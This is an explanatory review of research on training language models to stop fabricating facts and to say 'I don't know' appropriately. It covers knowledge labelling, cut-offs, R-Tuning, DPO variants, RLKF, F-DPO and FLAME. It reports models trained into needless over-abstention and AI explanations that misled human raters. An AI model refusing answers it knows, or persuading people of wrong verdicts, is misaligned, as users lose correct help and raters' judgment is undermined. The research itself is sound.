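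Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with search. With 256 candidates to choose from, corrections selected with the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected by asking Gemma to grade its own.

Still, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the system mishandled 42% of those it caught. The probes were also trained on Gemini's labels of what was false, and Gemini graded the final results. The researchers checked labels by hand, but any Gemini errors they missed could have affected the training and then gone undetected in the evaluation.

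### Helping a person decide

A person may know things that a model doesn't, and AI can do some of the searching. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

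The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual online raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a vote among several was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters help with the difficult sentences. When raters saw only search results and quotations, their individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. It rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where the verdict was wrong.

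Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. This more persuasive help misled raters when the AI was wrong, despite warnings that the summary and evidence could be misleading.

The researchers also tried a short debate, in which raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The debate neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because they ignored it. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. They also cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

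The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy with voting and evidence-only help. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the researchers collected the assisted ratings later and let earlier participants return. In a further round, unaided raters improved to 82.7% on the full set. Showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

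Specialists seem harder to mislead. In Huang and colleagues' study of research reports, experts who were wrong switched to the AI's correct verdict 80% of the time. Those who were right kept their verdict 83% of the time when the AI disagreed. But on the 11.2% of test claims where the expert and the AI were both wrong, no expert went on to find the right answer.

### Cost, independence and missed errors

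| Correctness signal | Cost | Independence from the trained model | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge using its own memory | One model call per answer | Partial, even across model families | Shared misconceptions and facts that neither model knows |
| Reward model | Very low per answer, after people have supplied comparisons | Partial, since developers often build it from the same starting model | Fluent, confident fabrications |
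| Agreement among samples | About 10 to 16 answers per question | None | Errors that the model repeats every time |
| Probe | Very low per answer, after another judge has supplied labels | Little, although the labels can come from outside | Many self-consistent errors, and mistakes in the labels |
| Person with AI help | About four minutes per sentence in Jain's study | Highest, unless the person defers to the AI | Errors with persuasive reasons, and those that fool both |

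Jain's system suggests a way to control the cost, because people had to check only 15% of the sentences. But it sent them only the sentences on which the AI agreed with itself least. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were in the 280 sentences people checked. No person saw the other 125 or so, because the AI was more confident about those sentences. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

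Another model could look for errors among the confident verdicts. Gorbett's team trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only about 0.65 on new datasets. A developer could also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts without seeing the AI's decisions. This would miss most of the errors but would give an estimate of how many fabrications the training data still reward.

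## Finding out what the model knows

A reference source or a judge can show that 3 July is the wrong date for a person's birthday, but not whether a particular model should abstain when asked for it. "I don't know" is the better response only if the model lacks the date.

### Why models need their own labels

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, measured what happens when a developer trains a model on labels made for a different model. Each of their "Idk" datasets is built for one model and pairs each trivia question with a correct answer if that model can answer it, or an admission of ignorance if it can't. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on its own dataset and, separately, on datasets built for two other models. The figures are shares of all test questions. An abstention is needless if Llama 2 could reliably answer the question before this fine-tuning.

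| Model whose knowledge set the labels | Right answers | Justified abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

The borrowed datasets also contained a larger share of "I don't know" labels, and Cheng and colleagues think this made the model abstain more. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm comes from labels that are wrong for the model and how much from too many abstentions.

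Borrowing works better for facts that hardly any model knows. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. Every model lacked at least 67% of the facts in each language. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family also lacked it 76% to 99% of the time. Of the facts that at least one of the two models lacked, both lacked 75% to 91%. They shared much less knowledge, as both knew only 16% to 61% of the facts that at least one knew.

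Most of that contrast would appear even if the gaps in the models' knowledge were random. Two models that each lacked a random 90% of the facts would overlap by 82% on unknown facts and 5% on known ones. The actual overlap exceeded chance by more for known facts than for unknown ones. Borrowed "unknown" labels were also only 4 to 22 percentage points more accurate than assuming that the second model knew nothing. They are a reasonable starting point for very obscure facts, but of little use for questions that many models can answer.

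Labels of what one model knows can be reused to train another in the same family, but it matters which model they come from. Gemma 4 12B lacked 98% of the facts that the 31B version lacked, so the larger model's "unknown" labels would mostly be right for the smaller one. But the larger model knew nearly twice as many facts in Arabic, so the smaller model's labels would teach it to withhold some facts it knows.

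### Sampling, grading and choosing a cut-off

To label a question, a developer samples several answers from the model, grades each against a reference answer and calculates the share that are correct. The training target is a correct answer if that share reaches a chosen cut-off, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia correctly in 9 of 10 samples, dates a minor treaty correctly in 4 and never gets Adam Kalai's birthday right. A cut-off of 50% keeps the answer about the capital and replaces the other two with "I don't know". A cut-off of 30% also keeps the treaty's date.

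Researchers have chosen very different cut-offs for deciding what a model knows. Cheng and colleagues normally required all ten answers to be right, while Yang, Chern and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty*, required only one in ten. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, took 256 samples and labelled a question as outside the model's knowledge only if every answer was wrong. *TIAR* (2026) also requires every sampled answer to be wrong. Aijaz and colleagues took eight samples and used three labels: "known" for at least 75% correct, "weak" for 25% up to 75%, and "unknown" for below 25%.

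| Rule | Capital (9 of 10) | Treaty (4 of 10) | Birthday (0 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten right (Cheng and colleagues) | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| At least 75% right, or 25% for "weak" (Aijaz and colleagues) | Known | Weak | Unknown |
| At least one of ten right (Yang and colleagues) | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" |
| At least one of 256 right (Wei and colleagues) | Answer | Answer | Depends on the other 246 samples |

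A cut-off is a correctness threshold, so it implies a penalty for errors. A cut-off of one in ten implies a penalty of 0.11 points, and one in 256 implies only about 0.004. The reward that Wei's team used for reinforcement learning deducts a full point for an error, which implies a threshold of 50%, so it is inconsistent with their labels in the treaty example.

Chance also affects which side of the cut-off a question falls on. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, it will pass a test that requires ten correct answers out of ten only 35% of the time. If it gets a question right 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. The developer would then train it to state an answer that it almost never produces, which is the kind of example Schulman warned about.

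Cheng's team found that stricter cut-offs made the model more "truthful", which they defined as the combined share of right answers and justified abstentions. But under a ten-out-of-ten rule, declining to name the capital counts as justified, so some of the apparent gain may come from the definition.

To avoid committing to one cut-off, they also combined datasets built with ten different cut-offs, added one in which every response was an abstention, and stated a confidence level in each prompt. The fine-tuned model could then be made more cautious or bolder through the prompt, much as it might be under an open rubric, and it was slightly more truthful than the model trained with a single cut-off.

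### Relabelling unfamiliar examples

The simplest use of these labels is supervised fine-tuning, though Cheng and colleagues also turned them into preference pairs for DPO. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why relabelling works. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For one copy, the training answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. For the other, they changed the answers to unfamiliar questions to use only two of those letters.

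Both copies tended to answer familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's guesses spread over all four letters, while the second copy's shifted towards the two letters. The training was otherwise identical, so the unfamiliar examples must have set the model's default guess. When Kang's team replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar.

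R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known version of this method. Wei's team used it as a baseline, with labels from their 256-sample test. They trained on one set of questions, tested on four and gave the models no search results. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Wrong answers, before and after | Right answers, before and after | Penalty $L$ above which the change pays |
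|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.4% and 11.3% | 22.7% and 9.8% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1% and 33.5% | 32.1% and 19.9% | 0.62 |

By this measure the relabelling was worthwhile even if an error is penalised no more than a right answer is rewarded. However, the models lost between a third and three fifths of their right answers. Abstaining also spread to a different kind of task. On school mathematics problems, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained 91.3% of the time and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%, so the relabelling was not the only cause of the drop.

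### Questions in between

Kang and colleagues explain what happens with entirely unfamiliar questions, but not with partly familiar ones, such as the one about the treaty. With a single cut-off, a question the model gets right four times in ten counts as either fully known or fully unknown.

Yang's team tried two alternatives on Llama 2 13B. One kept the cut-off of one in ten but added a statement of confidence to each answer, such as "I'm not completely sure about this". The other, called Multisample, turned all ten samples into training examples. For the treaty, these would be four correct answers and six copies of "I don't know".

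| Method | Abstained when it could not answer correctly | Abstained on questions it used to get right | Abstained on questions about unseen papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Single cut-off | 47.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| Single cut-off with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 86.2% |

The last column comes from 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the researchers designed so that the model could not know the answers. A single cut-off transferred poorly to these questions. Multisample did much better, but it also abstained needlessly more often.

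As with preference pairs, labelling every sample separately puts the effective threshold at about 50% if the model always gives its most probable response, as it did in Yang's tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a 10% threshold with a stricter one rather than from handling uncertainty better.

Another option is to discard the doubtful questions. In *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), An, Lou and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the internal activity, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned settings, the distance from the boundary is

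$$d(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The researchers kept the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, labelled each by the side it fell on, and fine-tuned the model on only those questions.

They scored the results from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how well the model answered known questions and how well it abstained on unknown ones. On trivia questions, Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 with the farthest quarter, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. R-Tuning scored 75.0, and a stricter variant that kept only questions the model got right in all ten samples or in none scored 76.2. Discarding questions with mixed results therefore achieved about half of the farthest quarter's gain over ordinary R-Tuning.

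Discarding them has a drawback that these scores don't measure. A 30% threshold and a 75% threshold give different results for questions like the one about the treaty. A developer who removes such questions gives the model no examples of when to switch from answering to saying "I don't know".

Finding the doubtful questions also takes most of the computing time. When Aijaz's team repeated the test on 5,004 facts with Gemma 4 12B, 98.9% of "unknown" labels and 93.3% of "known" ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of "weak" ones did. A single sample identified unknown facts with 91% to 97% precision. The researchers therefore suggest sampling every question once and taking more samples only when the first answer is right. For Gemma 4 12B, this would cut the computing time on an eight-GPU machine from about 39 hours to about 7. The saving depends on how obscure the facts are, and on easier questions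 one wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

### Lucky guesses and unlucky labels

A model can guess a correct answer without knowing it. If it picks at random between two options, it has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a cut-off of one correct answer in ten would nearly always label the question as known. Requiring ten out of ten would almost eliminate this error.

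Results from Wei's team on questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?" fit this explanation. After R-Tuning, the model abstained on 5.8% of them, down from 10.7%, and its wrong answers rose from 39.8% to 43.7%. The researchers did not test whether lucky guesses in the training labels caused these changes.

Grading mistakes usually push labels the other way, marking facts the model knows as "I don't know". In a pilot by Aijaz's team, the number of facts that counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 once the grader accepted alternative names and spellings. Without that correction, four fifths of the known facts would have been labeled "I don't know". Strict cut-offs magnify such errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random, a model that is always right will fail a test requiring ten correct answers out of ten about 40% of the time.

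The wording of the question can also change the verdict. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six quicker methods of finding knowledge gaps, including asking the model how confident it is and offering "none of the above" as an option. With Mistral 7B on a multiple-choice test, adding typos changed 8% to 20% of the verdicts, depending on the method, and shuffling the answer options changed 7% to 37%. On another test, two of the methods agreed on only 7% of questions, because some methods flag almost everything as unknown and others almost nothing. Grading repeated samples, which none of the six methods does, may be more stable, but it would still be prudent to spread the samples over several phrasings of a question.

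Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, matters as well. Suppose a model divides its probability between the right date, with probability $p$, and one wrong date. Treating each date as a single choice, at temperature $T$ it gives the right one with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If $p$ is 60%, the model is right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 66% at 0.6 and always at 0. If $p$ is 40%, it is right 40% of the time at 1, 34% at 0.6 and never at 0. Cheng's team sampled at 1.0, Aijaz's at 0.7 and Wei's at 0.6, so the same cut-off would not be quite equivalent across the three studies. It is safest to sample at the temperature users will get.

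### Knowledge that changes with the setting

A label can also depend on the language and on how long the model reasons. Gemma 4 12B knew 6.5% of Aijaz's facts in Arabic and 10.0% in English. When it reasoned before answering, the shares rose to 9.0% and 11.7%. Access to search matters too, since a model that cannot recall a treaty may find it on a web page. Training on labels collected without search would then teach the model to abstain on questions it could answer by searching.

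Training changes which questions the model can answer. Wei's team added their labels to the reward in reinforcement learning, giving the model a point for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the average score. They suspect the labels went out of date as the model changed, but they didn't test this by probing the model again during training. Their very low cut-off could also have contributed, since the model got no such credit for abstaining on a question it had got right even once.

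### Evidence inside the model

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Aijaz and colleagues looked for such a signal by training probes on three models' internal activity just before they began to answer. Given one known and one unknown fact, the probes ranked them correctly 89% to 95% of the time. Probes that used only the length of the question or the popularity of the topic were right at most 60% of the time. The test left out "weak" facts, so it was easier than the task a developer faces.

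The signal doesn't always affect what the model does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the scores that a model gives to possible first words of its response:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of word $t$ after prompt $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of words that begin an abstention, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other words. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, but 27% of those questions had a margin of zero or more.

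The researchers then searched for the parts of each network that determine the margin, and found that typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those in earlier layers favour answering, while others in later layers favour abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components hardly reduced unsupported answers, even at a thousand times their normal strength. But a small classifier using the activity of all these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin was.

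These results suggest that some fabrication is a failure to use information the model already has. They may not apply fully to forgotten birthdays, because the test questions had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

### Where the reference answers come from

Internal signals don't remove the need for references, since researchers train the probes on graded answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta produced references in bulk. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a passage from its own pretraining data, then answered it several times without the passage. Llama 3 also judged the answers, using the passage as a reference. If they were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal as the training target.

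This method needs no human-written answers and tests the model on facts it has seen but may not have retained. However, the method inherits any errors in the passages and cannot produce questions about facts absent from the training data.

A developer can create questions the model can't answer by asking about invented things, because any specific answer must be a fabrication. When Cheng's team tested this, the questions proved too easy. Llama 2 7B, given only an instruction to admit ignorance, abstained on 92% of questions about made-up entities but on only about 54% of the real trivia questions it could not reliably answer. Models seem less likely to abstain when a name is familiar, so training data needs questions about real people that the model can't answer, such as birthdays it has never learned.

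## Building the preference pairs and training on them

Suppose testing shows that a model can name the capital of Australia but doesn't know Adam Kalai's birthday. The two questions need different preference pairs.

| Question | Chosen | Rejected | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia (known) | "Canberra" | "I don't know" | Withholding a fact the model has |
| Capital of Australia (known) | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | An occasional slip |
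| Kalai's birthday (unknown) | "I don't know" | "3 July" | Fabrication |

Two other pairs would fit the ranking but do harm. Preferring "I don't know" to "Sydney" would discourage an answer the model nearly always gets right, and preferring Kalai's true birthday to "I don't know" would repeat the mistake Schulman warned about.

### Why the pairs must cover both kinds of question

If a developer collects only fabrications and pairs each with "I don't know", then "I don't know" is always the preferred answer. The model can then satisfy the training by abstaining on every question, even ones it can answer, such as the capital of Australia. If the data contain only questions the model can answer, "I don't know" is always the rejected answer, and the model learns never to use it.

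The proportions matter too. Take a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart, and let $u$ be the share of answer-versus-abstention pairs in which the abstention is the chosen response. Let $m$ be the change in the model's log-odds of abstaining, relative to the frozen copy. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = u$, which gives

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a dataset in which abstention wins 60% of these pairs multiplies the odds of abstaining by 58, on both known and unknown questions. At 40%, it divides the odds by 58, and at 50% it leaves them unchanged. Training usually stops well before the odds change this much, and a real model can partly tell known questions from unknown ones, but an imbalanced dataset still shifts the odds in the same direction.

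After DPO, a model can abstain far too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice science questions where it was never the correct answer. A DPO-trained version of the small model SmolLM2 1.7B picked it 86.5% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the baseline model, and adding the option lowered the DPO-trained model's accuracy by 49 points. This result comes from a single run, and one-sided preference pairs are only one possible cause.

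Researchers also use two-sided pairs in other settings. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the chosen response is an honest abstention when a model lacks the tool it needs, and correct use of the tool when it is available. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) combines 100 legal questions with six versions of the retrieved passages. The preferred response is an answer if the passages contain enough information and an abstention otherwise. The same question can therefore have either preference, which makes it harder for the reward model to rely on the topic alone. Of 3,600 comparisons, only 1,220 had a clear winner and became preference pairs.

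### Idk-DPO

Cheng and colleagues built pairs of this kind for Llama 2 7B in a method they call Idk-DPO. They first fine-tuned the model on half of its "Idk" dataset, so that it already abstained sometimes. They then sampled several responses from it to each question in the other half. On known questions they chose a correct response over "I don't know", and on unknown ones they chose "I don't know" over an incorrect response. They did not pair correct answers with incorrect ones.

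The figures below are shares of all test questions. The last two columns are calculated from the other columns and the share of unknown questions (55%).

| Method | Right answers | Justified abstentions | Errors and needless abstentions | Unknown questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
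| Idk-DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Reward model picks the best of ten responses | 38.4% | 40.6% | 21.0% | 14.4% |

Idk-DPO gave many more right answers than fine-tuning alone, presumably because half of its recipe penalises needless abstention. But the model also answered nearly twice as many unknown questions. Some of those answers were right, since "unknown" here includes questions the model gets right nine times in ten. Even so, errors probably rose from the 6% seen after fine-tuning alone.

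On Natural Questions, which the researchers didn't train on, the combined share of right answers and justified abstentions was 69.9% after fine-tuning and 66.5% after DPO. DPO is therefore better seen as a correction for over-abstention than as a further step towards caution. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to correct over-abstention in models that answer questions about images.

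Cheng's team also had to change the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Their model sometimes failed to reproduce its stock abstention sentence. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.01, raised the combined share of right answers and justified abstentions from 66.1% to 77.9%.

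Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the researchers' program recognised an abstention only by its stock wording and could count a reworded one as an error. When they relaxed the cut-off for counting a question as known to five right answers out of ten, the model used the stock wording reliably, and the extra term lowered the score from 74.3% to 72.4%.

### Two methods with the same name

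In 2024 two teams independently proposed "reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback" (RLKF). Both train a reward model on preference pairs that depend on what the language model knows, then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. They differ in how they treat questions that the language model gets right only some of the time.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, sampled several answers to each arithmetic question from Llama 2 7B. If all the answers were right, they ranked a correct answer above a refusal. If all were wrong, they ranked a refusal above a wrong answer. If only some were right, they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one and included no refusal in the pair. A question like the one about the treaty, which the model gets right four times in ten, would therefore not train it to choose between answering and refusing.

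For school mathematics problems, Xu's team built the preference pairs without using the reference answers. The pairs favoured answering when more than half of the samples agreed and refusing when fewer than half did. The abstention and error rates here are calculated from the team's reported accuracy and truthfulness scores.

| Model | Arithmetic: right, abstained, wrong | School mathematics: right, abstained, wrong |
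|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with no system prompt | 36.1%, 4.5%, 59.4% | 24.6%, 1.6%, 73.8% |
| Llama 2 with its default cautious prompt | 24.1%, 44.9%, 31.0% | 10.4%, 53.9%, 35.7% |
| After ordinary RLHF | 27.4%, 31.7%, 40.9% | 17.4%, 25.5%, 57.1% |
| After Xu's RLKF | 31.9%, 56.2%, 11.9% | 17.0%, 42.6%, 40.4% |

On arithmetic, RLKF lost about 4 right answers per 100 questions but avoided 47 or 48 wrong ones. It did less well on school mathematics, where 70% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Arithmetic may be unusually easy to learn abstention on, because hard sums can be recognized by their long numbers, while a question about someone's birthday has no such clue.

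The other RLKF, from *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024), builds the same kinds of pairs as Xu's from known and unknown questions. But for mixed questions, it ranks the correct answer first, an expression of uncertainty second and the fabrication last. The model itself writes the expressions of uncertainty when prompted.

Across the five models, 45% to 52% of the data concerned known questions, 40% to 45% unknown ones and 8% to 10% mixed ones. The known and unknown shares are close partly because the labelling tool counts a response as correct if its score is above the median, so roughly half of the responses pass however much the model knows. The tool agreed with a human annotator on 81% of 200 examples.

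The reward models did poorly on mixed questions. The one for Llama 2 13B was right about 85% of the time on both known and unknown questions but only 60% of the time on mixed ones. After reinforcement learning, the five models' average scores on eight general benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the models abstained or made errors, so these gains aren't evidence that the models learned when to say "I don't know".

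### Pairs that a model writes or repairs

OpenAI had GPT-4 write some of its own training pairs, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It did this only for closed-domain fabrications, where an answer adds details that aren't in the text it should rely on. The process had four steps:

1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. GPT-4 read the prompt and its answer, and listed any fabrications.
3. If there were any, GPT-4 rewrote the answer without them.
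4. GPT-4 checked the new answer. If it found no fabrications, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair. Otherwise the process repeated up to five times.

OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data. If GPT-4 overlooks a fabrication, that fabrication will probably appear in both versions, so the pair neither rewards nor penalises it. If GPT-4 wrongly lists a true detail as fabricated, the pair trains the model to leave out something correct.

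The method doesn't help with birthdays, because there is no supplied text to check them against. For such open-domain fabrications, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, along with further labelled comparisons. It reports that its measures against fabrication raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. This is weak evidence for the synthetic pairs, because the increase reflects all the measures together and TruthfulQA tests general knowledge.

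Existing datasets can also contain pairs that reward fabrication. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a confident answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, marks each response as true or false and swaps the two labels when only the chosen one is false. It then changes the loss for each pair to

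$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here $m$ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is false and 0 if both responses have the same label. The margin $\lambda$ was 100 in the main experiments.

The margin keeps the weight on a pair's gradient high as $m$ grows. In ordinary DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, that weight falls below 1% of its maximum once $m$ reaches 50. With a margin of 100, it is still above 99% at $m = 50$.

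The researchers started with about 80,000 existing pairs, had GPT-4o-mini label the responses, and added false versions of true answers. They ended up with 45,000 pairs. This table shows four of the seven models they trained. A response counts as a fabrication if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Fabrications before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
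| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased fabrication in five of the seven models. F-DPO reduced it in all except Gemma 2 2B, which fabricated more after training than before. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping labels alone gave a fabrication rate of 3.6%, the margin alone gave 3.2%, and both together gave 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training data and the results, so its own factual errors could have gone unnoticed, although its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8).

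F-DPO can't create an abstention that isn't in the data. About 10,000 of the pairs contained two false answers, which still trained the model to prefer one fabrication to another. Removing these pairs reduced fabrication further in two models but increased it in three. If the model doesn't know the answer, a developer could instead add "I don't know" to the pair and rank it above both false answers, though Chaduvula and colleagues didn't try this.

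### Long answers

A model usually knows some of the facts in a biography and not others. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks whole answers by factual precision, the share of their claims that are correct. For each instruction that calls for facts, the model writes several answers, and an automatic checker looks up the claims in each. The answer with the highest precision becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

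The researchers discard a pair if one answer follows the instruction much better than the other, and they mix the remaining pairs with ordinary helpfulness pairs. The full method also changes the earlier fine-tuning: it replaces human-written answers to factual instructions with the model's own. These results are averages per biography for Llama 2 70B.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Precision |
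|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The same, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| The same, then DPO for precision | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| Full FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Compared with DPO for helpfulness, FLAME produced 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones per biography, though false claims still outnumbered true ones. The model also didn't learn to indicate which facts it lacked. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, it just wrote a shorter biography with fewer mistakes.

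In a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B, the researchers took the chosen biographies from a version of the model with access to search and the rejected ones from the model without it. The chosen biographies were more accurate, but training on these pairs raised the number of false claims from 23.7 to 34.9. When the researchers took both biographies from the model without search and ranked them by precision, false claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7. This is good evidence for leaving Kalai's true birthday out of the pairs if the model doesn't know it.

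Ranking whole answers is a blunt way to correct a single mistake. If the biography of Ada Lovelace with the wrong birthday loses to a different biography, DPO also pushes down its five true claims. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

When two responses begin with the same words, those terms cancel in the DPO loss, and only the text from the first difference onwards affects training. A developer can therefore keep the rest of the biography and change just the sentence that contains the date:

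| Chosen version | Likely side effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out the date | Teaches the model to omit facts without telling the reader |
| "She was born in 1815" | None if the model knows the year; otherwise trains another guess |
| "She may have been born on 3 July 1815" | Keeps the false date in front of the reader |
| "I don't know her exact date of birth" | May spread to dates the model knows, unless other pairs reject it there |

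The last version comes closest to abstaining on a single fact. These side effects are predictions based on how DPO works, not experimental results. Mask-DPO instead works within existing responses. As Chaduvula and colleagues describe it, the method uses finer-grained labels to reduce the influence of fabricated content, but requires more annotation and computing.

### What pairs teach by accident

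A model can learn any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones. Most fabrications are longer than "I don't know", so preference pairs for questions the model can't answer also reward short responses. They also reward the phrase "I don't know" regardless of the question.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) identify two ways DPO picks up spurious features. The feature's average can differ between chosen and rejected responses, or the feature can correlate with real quality. Using "I don't know" equally often as the chosen and the rejected response removes the average difference for that phrase, but not for other features, such as the style of the answers.

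Differences in style between chosen and rejected answers can do more damage than differences in length. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, taught models new facts from documents, then built pairs with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. On the QuALITY reading test, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. On AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, the share was 85%. Ordinary DPO made the model less likely to give these correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

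Their remedy has an AI judge find the pairs that differ only in style and reverses them. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is really wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 100 pairs that differ in fact and 200 that differ only in style, each style-only pair gets a weight of one half. The two groups' opposing effects on style then cancel, leaving the difference in facts. They cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same for every pair.

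| Training | Accuracy on QuALITY | Accuracy on AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% at best | 73.8% |
| DPO with a correction for length only | 57.3% | Not reported |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% at best | 98.2% |

Correcting for length alone recovered just over a third of the improvement on QuALITY. The experiments were about learning new facts, not abstention, but the same problem could affect the pair "Canberra" over "Sydney". If every correct answer comes from an encyclopedia and every wrong one from the model, the model may learn to sound like an encyclopedia. Taking both answers from the model's own samples avoids most of this problem.

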